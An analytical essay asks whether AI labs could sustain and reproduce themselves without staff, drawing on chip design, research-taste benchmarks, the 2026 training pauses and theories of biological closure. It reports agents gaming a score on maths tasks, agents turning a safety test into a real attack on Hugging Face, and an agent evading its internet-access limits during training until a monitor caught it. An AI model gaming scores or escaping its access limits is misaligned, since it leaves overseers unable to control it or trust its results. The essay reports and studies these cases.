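AI contributes more to chip design than to any other physical part of the chain, because a chip design is a file that software can edit and test. In 2025, AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, by removing unneeded bits. Google's engineers checked the change and put it into an upcoming chip. The contribution was modest because the ordinary tools that turn a design into a detailed circuit had independently found the same improvement.

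By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of chips. He describes this as TPU brains helping to design TPU bodies. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster or cheaper the circuit makes the chip, so it is hard to tell whether this contribution is much larger than the one from 2025.

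Claims about AI in chip design can be hard to check, as a long dispute over layout shows. Designers have to place large blocks, such as banks of memory, so that the wires between them are short and signals arrive on time. In 2021, Google researchers claimed in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could do this in under six hours and match or beat the results of human experts, who might need months.

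Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from what Google had published and tested it against older ones. In 2023, they reported that commercial software and simulated annealing usually did better. (Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeping all those that improve it and, as it goes on, fewer and fewer of those that make it worse.) Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair, because the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips and had used far less computing power. They also pointed out that Google had used the method in several generations of TPU.

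Both sides may be partly right. A method can be useful at Google, with its experience and computing power, without being better than the alternatives elsewhere. Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests on Google's confidential designs. The result of the removal test is the same even if Google's claims are correct, because designers have other tools that produce working layouts.

If the human designers stopped work, a plant could at first keep making last year's chip from the existing files. But the chips would stop improving, and Google would have nobody to decide what the next one should do or to approve a design before spending heavily to make it.

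### Making chips, and the machines that make them

Chip plants are among the most automated factories. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed containers of silicon wafers between machines, and software routes each one. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps over several months. People rarely handle the wafers, but they maintain and adjust the machines, replace worn parts, investigate defects, and keep the plant supplied with pure gases and chemicals. Without this work, a plant would probably stop making usable chips within days.

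Here too, AI's recorded contributions are to calculations. Substrate, a company developing new ways to make chips, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern on a wafer. Google DeepMind says the simulations now run several times as fast. Better simulations may later lead to better machines, but people still have to build the machines.

Anthropic acknowledges that a sudden fall in the supply of computing power or electricity would slow AI progress, however good models had become at research. A lab could respond by using its chips more efficiently. Google recovered 0.7% of its computing resources this way, but savings of that size would not make up for a long interruption in deliveries.

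Memory is one of the tightest constraints. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data can move quickly between them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. In late 2025, SK Hynix and Micron said customers had already committed to buying everything they would make in 2026. This memory also fails often. It caused 22.9% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other component, so a lab needs it for repairs as well as for growth.

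The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme ultraviolet light machines used to print the finest circuits. It relies on Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers, and its engineers help install the machines in customers' plants and keep them running. If ASML closed, the existing machines would go on printing chips for as long as their owners could find spare parts and people who knew how to fit them.

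## Who chooses the goals, judges the results and can stop the work

People build and repair machines, and they also decide what to use them for. At a lab, someone chooses which problems to work on, sets the measure of success, accepts or rejects results, and approves a model's release. Others raise money, sign contracts and answer to the law. These decisions act as constraints because they steer work and remain in place afterwards, as a research plan does, for example, after months of work. They also go out of date, so somebody has to keep making new ones. AI systems could take over the judgement in these decisions by getting better at it, but they will also get the authority only if people and the law allow it.

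### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. From each session, it picked a moment when the researcher's choice of direction led the work astray for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Across the 129 moments, the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

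Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the model's 64% win rate does not mean that it chooses better than a researcher. Anthropic used the researcher's choices as a baseline for comparing models. To check whether the judge favoured models, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If every moment in research were one of these two kinds, a model with those win rates would beat the researcher overall only when more than about two-thirds of the researcher's steps were poor. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

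A lab could gain a lot by following the model where the researcher decided poorly and the researcher elsewhere, but someone would have to recognise the poor decisions at the time. The researcher had also already chosen the problem in every session.

### Problems that come with a score

Models may already design experiments better than people when the problem and the measure of success are fixed in advance. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results. The same separate agent wrote and ran the code in every run, which separated judgement from programming skill. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

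Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time a model and an expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours on a chip and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the models seem to have improved more in speed than in results recently. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose results are quick and easy to check.

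Anthropic's project on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, in which agents closed 97% of the gap and two researchers 23%, had a single score too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Let *W* be the weak model's score, *S* the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and *C* its score after training on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is then

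(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

The two researchers had started from four earlier methods. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, could send any idea to a server, which returned a score for it.

The agents came up with the ideas, but people set up a project in which having many ideas was enough. The problem they chose had one objective score, and Anthropic calls it unusually well suited to automation. They gave each agent a different, vague starting point, because without one the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also disqualified entries that gamed the score. On maths tasks, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. The agents' best method carried over well to new maths tasks (0.94), less well to coding (0.47) and not measurably to Claude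 Sonnet 4.

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for poor taste, which would move the bottleneck from having ideas to evaluating them. The later study by Chen and colleagues used benchmarks fixed in advance to test whether a method worked, so nobody had to judge each result. People set those benchmarks before the work began, and a benchmark can stay in use long after the person who wrote it has left.

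### Problems without a score

Many research questions have no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two of them. For each, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on running models and a separate budget for chips.

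The agents did all the engineering, from repairing their computing environments to running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data and, when they failed, concluded that no such detector could exist. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should probably have started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

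Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written both. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the researchers who designed the study were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When the researchers repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways. But both companies have since released stronger models, and the result may not hold for them.

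A test of newer models gives a mixed picture. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave seven recent papers on language processing to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, even those ranked last. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have. However, Kanke found no evidence that they were better than simply taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. (Since the auditors were models too, this partly measures whether models agree with one another.)

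*ForeSci* (2026) tests how well models choose research directions. Models get only information available before a cutoff date, and the benchmark compares their choices with what the field went on to do. Turning a model into a research agent made its evidence easier to trace but did not consistently improve its choices.

Labs do not appear to have handed such decisions to AI agents. Kanke cites an assessment in which METR found no evidence that any of four frontier developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The assessment is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

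### How much judgement upkeep needs

If choosing problems is the part of research that matters most, a system that leaves it to people is only a capable assistant. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through great ideas. It says developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that models are good at this work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

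Even a small amount of human work can limit how fast the whole process goes. If people's part takes 5% of the original working time and can't be shortened, the work can go at most 20 times as fast, even if models do the rest instantly. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit with code review, and its staff also have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

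However, maintaining a service may take less judgement than improving it. A lab could keep its service going without new research ideas by repeating last year's training recipe on newer data. Models might manage this fairly soon, but they would also have to notice when an old test no longer measured what customers need, or when the recipe had stopped working and they needed to start over. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at abandoning an approach, even after repeated warnings.

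### The pauses of 2026

People stopped or delayed work on successors several times in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents turned a safety test into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open models. The next month, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that it moved resources into safety.

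On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an automated monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes, and that staff received it three minutes later and intervened. OpenAI decided never to restart that run. It also suspended training, evaluation and tool-using work for its latest models, while ChatGPT stayed in service.

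Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. AI agents had helped OpenAI prepare for the restart by attacking its defences so that it could repair the weaknesses they found. In an earlier review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

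Also in September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

Anthropic's pauses were more limited. 北京商报 reports that by late September the company had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next flagship model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research was continuing, and he said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

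These pauses are good evidence that staff can stop training, but they provide little evidence about whether training needs staff. The removal test is about what would happen if people contributed nothing, and people were hard at work during the pauses. If OpenAI's staff had gone home on 20 September, nobody would have read the alarm, and the run would probably have continued until something broke. The pauses were also short compared with the year or so that a model stays useful.

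The September pause covered a little of the test's other half, because OpenAI's staff couldn't use their most capable agents for much of their work. The company kept going, but the pause lasted only 11 days, and staff presumably still had older models.

### Veto and contribution

Someone who can stop a system does not necessarily maintain it. Bacteria can kill an animal, for example, without ever having kept it alive. However, anyone who supplies something a system cannot run without can stop it by withholding that supply, as power-station workers can by going on strike.

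Some vetoes also help to maintain the lab. Before a cell divides, its own proteins check the DNA and halt the division if they find damage, which allows time for repairs. A poison can halt division at the same stage without helping to maintain the organism. An engineer who rejects a faulty model helps to maintain the lab if the fault would have spoiled later models or driven customers away. A pause that protects other companies from the lab's agents may be justified but do little to maintain the lab itself.

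Required approvals are harder to classify. If a run cannot start until a manager signs, it will not start while she is away, so she is necessary by the removal test. That test does not show whether she contributes judgement or only gives permission. To find out, one should also ask whether the runs would go worse if the lab dropped the requirement.

The table classifies the main human roles on this basis, whether or not one counts the people as part of the system.

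| Role | If people stopped doing it and nothing required their approval | Veto or contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Models would choose, and on present evidence often poorly | Contribution |
| Setting the measure of success | Old graders would serve until models outgrew or exploited them | Contribution |
| Accepting results | More flawed or gamed results would go into later models | Both |
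| Releasing a model | Unfit models might go into service | Mostly veto |
| Halting a run | Training would continue | Veto, unless the halt prevents damage to the lab |
| Raising money | Spending would exceed income until the reserves ran out | Contribution |
| Holding contracts and permits | Supplies and permissions would lapse as they expired | Contribution |
| Enforcing the law against the lab | The lab would face fewer limits | Veto |

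A lab can keep making successor models for a time without releasing them. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have said that some of their new models may never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A lab could still use an unreleased model to write training code for the next one, though it would not earn income from selling it.

### Money and law

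Even with that income, OpenAI depends on investors. Between April and June 2026 it took in $6.7 billion and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to press reports cited by 刘, so revenue covered about 35% of its operating costs. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, which would cover losses at OpenAI's rate for about 20 months. People decide whether to invest such sums, and a lab that runs at a loss could not keep buying chips without that money. Exame reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation.

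The law can let outsiders who take no part in making AI models block a model's release. UA.News reports that Amodei, in his November essay, proposed that US law require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

Contracts contribute more directly to keeping a lab running, because a supply agreement can govern deliveries of chips or electricity for years, and somebody has to renew it. A model can draft the agreement but cannot enter into it in its own name, because present law does not treat AI systems as legal persons. People would therefore still be needed to make contracts even if models negotiated better than any lawyer. A legislature could remove that need by changing the law, even if models became no more capable, but this would not give a model the ability to judge which problems are worth a year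 of work.

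## Whether closure can be partial, and whether the staff count as parts

The lab-and-machines system has so far left out the staff, which makes it easy to find work that the system can't do for itself. But a company's engineers seem to be parts of the company if anything is, and counting them in changes the answer. This leads to a dilemma:

1. The staff are either parts of the system or outside it.
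2. If they are parts, the system may well be closed, but so was any earlier firm that trained its workers and repaired its tools.
3. If firms without AI were closed in the same way, AI is not what makes a lab closed.
4. If the staff are outside, they supply constraints that the system needs and does not renew.
5. A system that needs constraints from outside is open.

So an AI lab is either closed for reasons unrelated to AI or not closed at all. Anyone who thinks AI is making labs self-producing has to reject at least one of the premises.

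### If the staff are parts

In a shipyard, older workers teach apprentices, who later teach others, and the yard's workshop repairs the cranes. The workers acquire their skill by using the yard's tools, and they use that skill to keep the tools in repair. Skill and tools therefore meet the 2015 definition of closure about as easily as model weights and training code do.

The same idea appears on a larger scale in *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter from NASA's summer 1980 study. Its engineers mostly wanted a factory that could copy itself on the Moon without people. But they noted that people could also live in such a factory and help it reproduce, and they called an industrialized nation a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines. In their account, people at first did nearly everything with help from a few machines, machines then took over the heavy and dangerous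 work, and computers would start to take over the logical work. On this view, AI continues a very old shift of labour from people to machines within a system that was already reproducing itself.

Premise 2 probably overstates how closed firms are. A shipyard doesn't make its own steel, an AI lab that counts its staff as parts still doesn't make its own chips, and neither produces adults who can read. Following these dependences outwards puts the boundary around something like an industrial economy, which the NASA engineers thought could clearly make all of its own machines, though they did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. This correction doesn't rescue the claim about AI labs, because it makes the lab one part of something that was closed before AI arrived.

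Premise 3 also has a good deal of support. The mutual dependence of people and machines is not new, since engineers have needed computers to design computer chips for decades. But in the shipyard, a person has to diagnose and fix every fault, whereas in an AI lab a model may find and correct a fault in the training code overnight, and the corrected code then trains another model. If we remove the people from a diagram of the shipyard, no chain of renewal remains, while a few short ones remain in the diagram of the lab. If we count the staff as parts, both diagrams are closed to about the same degree, so the verdict doesn't reflect what AI has changed.

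### Oxygen, vitamins and technicians

If the staff are outside the system, the obvious reply is that organisms also depend on things they do not make. Animals need air, for example, but they still maintain themselves. The NASA engineers made the same point about their factory, which could achieve complete closure while energy and materials still flowed through it. Premise 5 therefore needs an account of which kind of dependence makes a system open.

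One suggestion is that a system can depend on something external and still be closed if it uses that thing up. *A Matter of Time* distinguishes material causes, which a process transforms, from efficient causes, such as enzymes, which bring the transformation about. Oxygen and electricity would be material causes, while a technician would be an efficient cause because she is still there after a repair and can do another. An organism could then take in any amount of material and remain closed, but a lab that relied on technicians would not be closed.

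Vitamins are a problem for this suggestion. The human body cannot make thiamine (vitamin B1). It turns the thiamine in food into a helper molecule that sits inside certain enzymes and that each reaction leaves unchanged. The helper is therefore a constraint, or part of one, and people fall ill without a steady supply of thiamine. Gravity is also a problem, because it affects how bones grow, but no animal produces it or uses it up. Premise 5 cannot be right as it stands, because it would make human beings open systems.

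The vitamin and the technician also differ in what they contribute to renewal. Thiamine is an ingredient, which the body's own machinery modifies and combines with an enzyme it has built. The technician's trained hands and judgement are themselves the machinery of renewal. A lab that relies on her is in a similar position to a virus. The virus's genes determine which proteins the cell's ribosomes build, but the virus has no ribosomes of its own and cannot make any. Likewise, a model that told a technician which pump to replace would supply the instructions, but it would depend on the technician to carry them out.

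Premise 5 is more defensible if it says that a system is open with respect to whichever parts another system's machinery renews. A system may then be closed with respect to its code, which it renews itself, and open with respect to its pumps, which others renew. The distinction is also a matter of degree. If the lab's own robots installed chips that it had bought, the chips would be ingredients, somewhat like vitamins. But a chip has been through many hundreds of manufacturing steps, while a vitamin such as thiamine is a small molecule. A system that only assembled finished parts would be doing very little of its own production.

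### Recruited, trained and paid

Staff are hard to classify as parts of a lab. On the 2009 account, a system must produce and maintain its functional parts, and an engineer does not meet this condition. She existed before the lab hired her, and if it dismisses her she will find another job, whereas a heart does not survive long outside the body. Her knowledge of the lab's cluster comes closer, because she acquired it at the lab, it is of little use elsewhere, and it fades once she leaves.

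One could therefore count the knowledge as a part and the person as something the lab takes in from outside. That is reasonable, but it exaggerates what the lab has produced. Suppose the engineer is 27 when she joins and needs six months to learn the lab's systems. The lab has then supplied about 2% of the time it took to prepare her for the job, and her family, schools and previous employers supplied the rest. Other staff also do most of the teaching, so machines contribute little even to this 2%. Her salary helps to keep her at the lab, but it feeds her only through shops and kitchens, which is the kind of indirect dependence that Montévil and Mossio declined to count in their example of hunters and cooks.

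Engineers could be parts of a lab in about the way that insects are parts of the ecosystem in and around a bromeliad, a plant whose leaves hold a pool of water. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, describes how El-Hani and other researchers have extended the theory to ecosystems like this one. Each organism maintains itself, and the whole may not be fully closed, but the researchers still assign functions to the organisms. They use Montévil and Mossio's idea of a "tendency to closure", which treats closure as a matter of degree, so a group's members can depend on one another to a large extent while also depending on things outside the group.

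If this is acceptable, premise 1 is false as an exclusive choice, because staff are partly inside. Which boundary to use then depends on what one wants to find out. It makes sense to include staff when asking whether a company can keep itself going, but learning what AI has changed requires leaving them out, accepting that the system is open in many places, and asking how open it is.

### Garson's objection

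That a shipyard passes so easily may be a reason to distrust the test. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that organizational theories assign functions to things that plainly have none. He starts from an older example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose leaks gas that knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks them out, but nobody would call that its function.

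Requiring differentiation excludes the hose, since the leak has no distinct parts with distinct roles. Garson therefore offers panic disorder, which does have such parts. A person feels lightheaded, perhaps from a yoga posture, mistakes this for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards she watches her body more closely, so she notices more odd sensations. She also avoids the posture, so she never learns that it was harmless. The watchfulness, the false belief and the attacks each sustain the others in a different way, as the definition requires. But clinicians describe panic disorder as a dysfunction, and Garson sees no reason to think its parts have functions.

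Defenders could restrict functions to the parts of organisms. Garson replies that this would defeat the purpose of a theory meant to define systems in general, which its proponents apply to ecosystems. The restriction would also exclude AI labs by stipulation.

Rider reports a better answer from Mossio and Moreno, who distinguish closure from a cycle, such as billiard balls that knock one another around a frictionless table forever. The balls keep one another moving, but their motion does not make or repair any balls. Closure also belongs only to the most encompassing system, which here is the person rather than the "panic system", and panic attacks do nothing to maintain her.

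A lab could have something very like panic disorder. Suppose an automated grader has a flaw that makes it reward answers for sounding confident. The lab trains a model with this grader, and the model learns to prefer confident answers. The model then helps write the next grader, which has the same flaw. The grader, model and training data each play a distinct part in making the flaw persist. Calling the flaw a dysfunction of the lab, as panic disorder is a dysfunction of the person, requires the larger system to be closed. Nobody doubts that a person is closed, but whether a lab without its staff is closed is in dispute. If the staff are included to make the whole closed, the code path becomes a subsystem and is no longer closed by itself. Garson's objection is therefore harder to answer for AI labs than for organisms.

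Garson would look for functions in a history of selection rather than in closure. He is willing to say that the parts of a tumour have functions, because cancer cells vary and compete, and those that resist the immune system leave more descendants. He sees nothing comparable in panic disorder. In a later paper, *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, he argues that even the mainstream theories presented as ahistorical tacitly rely on history. By this standard, a diagram of which parts of a lab currently renew which others could not show that those parts have functions. One would have to ask how the lab came to keep a particular training routine and discard others, and a lab could have selected its routines in this way without being close to closed.

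### Rider's reply

Rider thinks that trading counterexamples misses the point of the theory, and that extra conditions will only lead to more marginal cases. In his view, closure of constraints is a highly general model, not a definition, and scientists should judge it by how well it guides research. He borrows from the ecologist Richard Levins the idea that a model can have at most two of generality, realism and precision. A theory meant to cover every living thing has to simplify, and a simplified model will fit some cases that nobody had in mind.

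In one of his examples, Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used the theory to model how breast tissue takes shape when cells grow in a three-dimensional laboratory culture. They identified several layers of constraints, including mechanical forces and the supply of nutrients. The experimenter controls many of these constraints, so she can add or remove one and see what changes.

Garson anticipated this kind of complaint. He points out that organizational theorists themselves appeal to intuitions about flames and hoses when they refine their conditions, so they can hardly object when a critic does the same. Panic disorder is also a real condition, and Garson's claim about it rests on how clinicians talk. Rider more or less concedes the first point, since he admits that most of the theorists have not described their work as model-building and argues only that they ought to see it that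 way.

Rider's reply is a fair defence of the theory as a research tool, but it limits what calling a lab closed can show. If closure is an idealised model, then calling a lab closed, like calling a gas ideal, requires saying how closely the description fits and for what purpose. The label alone cannot establish that the lab's parts have functions. The model can still predict which of an AI lab's constraints will fail, and in what order, when a given contributor withdraws.

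### How much of itself a factory could make

The NASA engineers treated closure as a quantity to calculate. Their factory would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and make 100 tons of its own components a year. They asked whether the factory could handle matter in all the necessary ways, generate enough energy, and control the whole process. If people on Earth supervised it, its information closure would be only partial, so on this scheme outside staff are a gap in closure like any other.

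The closure figure of 90–96% cited in the chapter comes from earlier studies of space factories that would not copy themselves. The remaining 4–10% consisted of "vitamin parts" that were light but hard to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

For their own design, the engineers estimated closure of materials, meaning how much of the factory's substance could come from lunar soil. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of factory is

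*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which they set at 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram for its iron. The soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If copper made up a thousandth of the factory, it would need about 75 kg of soil per kilogram to get enough.

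The last few per cent of closure require by far the most soil. The engineers found that 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram gave more than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kg for their own design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for a factory with the 84-element mixture that American industry consumed. They concluded that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper.

Having the right elements is much easier than making the parts. Whenever the factory cannot make some part, the designers have to add a machine that can, and that machine has parts of its own. If each part requires on average *m* further new parts, a list of *N* parts grows to

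*N* / (1 − *m*)

provided *m* is below 1. At *m* = 0.5 the list doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 it never ends. A lab that wanted to make its own chips would meet this problem quickly, because it would need lithography machines, then the mirrors and lasers inside them, and then the equipment for making those.

The engineers also describe the "Tukey Ratio", the share by mass of a system's inputs that must come from outside. Mass is a poor guide to importance, especially for an AI lab, which runs on the microelectronics that the lunar factory could import as vitamins. Fifty data centre technicians together weigh about four tonnes, so a measure based on mass would barely change if they left, however much the data centre depended on them.

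### Three ways to score a lab

Developers usually report something like the share of tasks that AI does, but this shows little about whether a system can run without people. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who took part in the work on the lunar factory, describe early examples. A Japanese government study planned an "unmanned" factory in which a crew of 10 would replace about 750 workers. This cut of nearly 99% in labour doesn't show how long the factory would run without the remaining 10. Another "unmanned" plant, where robots were to make robots, would open with 100 supervisory staff.

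One could instead count constraints, following the theory of closure. Models already take part in renewing five of the twelve constraints in the imaginary lab (the weights, training code, data pipeline, graders and scheduler), which gives a score of 42%. If one counts only constraints that would stay in good repair without people, the score is probably close to zero. The score also depends on how finely one divides the list, since cooling could be one entry or forty.

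A third measure is the time until something essential fails after people leave. It can give a very different result from the other two. A much more automated lab might have 10,000 tasks a week, of which AI systems and robots do 9,900. The machines also renew 190 of the 200 separate items that need renewal. One of the other ten is a coolant filter that clogs after four days unless a technician changes it, and the lab shuts down when it clogs. The next item to fail without people would last 90 days.

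| Version of the lab | Tasks done by machines | Items renewed from within | First failure after staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 99% | 95% | 4 days |
| With a filter ten times as large | 99% | 95% | 40 days |
| With a robot that changes the filter | 99% | 95.5% | 90 days |

The robot barely affects the first two scores because they are averages, but the lab needs all of its essential parts at once. Even having machines maintain all 200 items might not be enough. If each item independently had a 99% chance of lasting a month, the chance that all of them would last is only about 13% (0.99^200).

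Time to first failure is the most informative of the three measures, but it increases with durability as well as renewal. The larger filter multiplies the lab's score by ten without renewing anything. The Voyager space probes ran for more than forty years although nobody could replace their parts. The score also depends on who leaves, and it would be much lower if the grid's workers stopped along with the lab's staff.

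To correct for durability, we can compare how long the system lasts with how long its parts last. If chips last five years, a lab that runs alone for five years may only have worn out the chips it started with. But if it runs for fifteen, all the chips must have been replaced at least twice, and we can ask whether the replacements came from a storeroom, an outside supplier or the lab itself. Current labs would fail long before this comparison became useful. Going by Meta's figures, even a large training run would probably stall within about a month without human help.

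## Whether a lab run without people would be self-producing

Present labs are a poor test of the theory of closure because they would stop so soon without people. A system that kept going would be a better test. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defines such a system in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She calls AI self-sufficient when AI systems, together with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, can keep increasing their own numbers without any mental or physical work from people. If a plague killed everybody, the machines would keep running and repair whatever broke.

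Closure doesn't require growth, so the thought experiment can leave that out, but it has to be exact about other things:

1. AI systems and robots do the research and run the data centres, power stations, mines and chip plants, along with the factories that supply them.
2. No person works, decides, pays or gives permission.
3. Sunlight, air, water and ore still come from outside, and the system starts with the machines, designs and text that people left behind.
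4. The system runs until it has replaced every part it started with at least twice. Since some buildings last for decades, this takes a century or more.

The imaginary lab would be free of some constraints, because it would have no customers, permits or supply contracts. It would still have to divide its robots between the mines and the chip plants, so a scheduler would take over part of money's current role.

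"Lab" is also a misleading word for a system with its own steelworks and lithography mirror makers, because such a system is an industrial economy with a research department.

### Applying the definitions

The model weights depend on training code and chips. The chips depend on lithography machines, which depend on the robots that repair them. Factories make the robots, and models run the factories. Each constraint therefore depends on others and helps to generate others, as the 2015 definition requires. The smith's hammer and anvil also met that definition, but they failed the removal test, which this system passes by stipulation. The system would also satisfy Rosen's stricter condition.

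The system is also differentiated because the cooling pumps and training programs it produces help maintain it in different ways. On the 2009 account, its pumps would have functions in the same sense that hearts do.

Machines that cannot maintain themselves individually may form a more tightly closed whole than people who can. This bears on the objection that a whole economy, like Montévil and Mossio's hunters and cooks, is too loose to count as a single closed system. The steps between a hunt and the upkeep of anybody's body take place mostly inside people. Meat maintains a hunter only after her own organs have turned it into tissue. A robot arm with a worn joint doesn't heal, so another machine has to fit a new joint, and that is the last process to shape the arm. Because the machines depend on each other this directly, they are more like organs than like members of a group.

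People would have designed the first version of everything, but on the organizational account a part's function depends on the present system and not on its origin. (Garson would still ask for a history of selection, which a century of keeping the designs that worked might supply.)

A lab run without people would be self-producing if nothing were missing, but this conclusion shows little because the thought experiment assumes that condition. The more serious objections are that machines would lack something even then.

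### Building the reader as well as the text

*A Matter of Time* allows an agent to be made of any material, including silicon, but sets strict requirements for how it is organized. The central requirement is "semantic closure", an idea from the theorist Howard Pattee. A system has semantic closure when its symbols help build the machinery that reads them, as DNA does when it specifies the enzymes that read DNA.

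A language model alone does not meet this requirement, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors, or the devices through which it acts. But it could become part of a larger physical organization that renewed all of these. Any claim about agency would then apply to that organization rather than to the model.

*A Matter of Time* includes a provisional index for semantic closure. An investigator lists the system's interpreters, meaning the parts that turn symbols into effects, and gives each a weight *W* for how much the system's survival depends on it. Let *P* be 1 if the system itself produces and maintains the interpreter, and 0 if something outside does. Let *F* be 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between what the system senses and what it does, and 0 otherwise. The index is

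sum of (*W* × *P* × *F*) / sum of *W*

For a lab, the interpreters might be the compilers that turn code into chip instructions, the chips that carry out those instructions, and the factory machinery that turns a design file into a circuit. Suppose all three matter equally and *F* is 1 for each. A present lab then scores at most one third, and only if we generously credit its models with maintaining the compilers, while the system without people scores 1.

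A full score would support a claim of autonomy, which in this theory is weaker than agency. An agent must also anticipate, which means using an organization it has made itself to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. A collective, such as a city or an institution, must do this as a whole. A thousand models might each plan well without anything planning for the whole industry, in which case the industry could produce itself without being an agent.

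### Jaeger's three differences

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that machines of the present kind will almost certainly never be agents. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, rests the case on three differences between organisms and algorithms:

1. Organisms manufacture themselves, and their basic goal of staying alive comes from this. Algorithms get their goals and their computing environment from outside.
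2. In an organism, the counterparts of software and hardware continually make each other. Computers keep the two as separate as possible.
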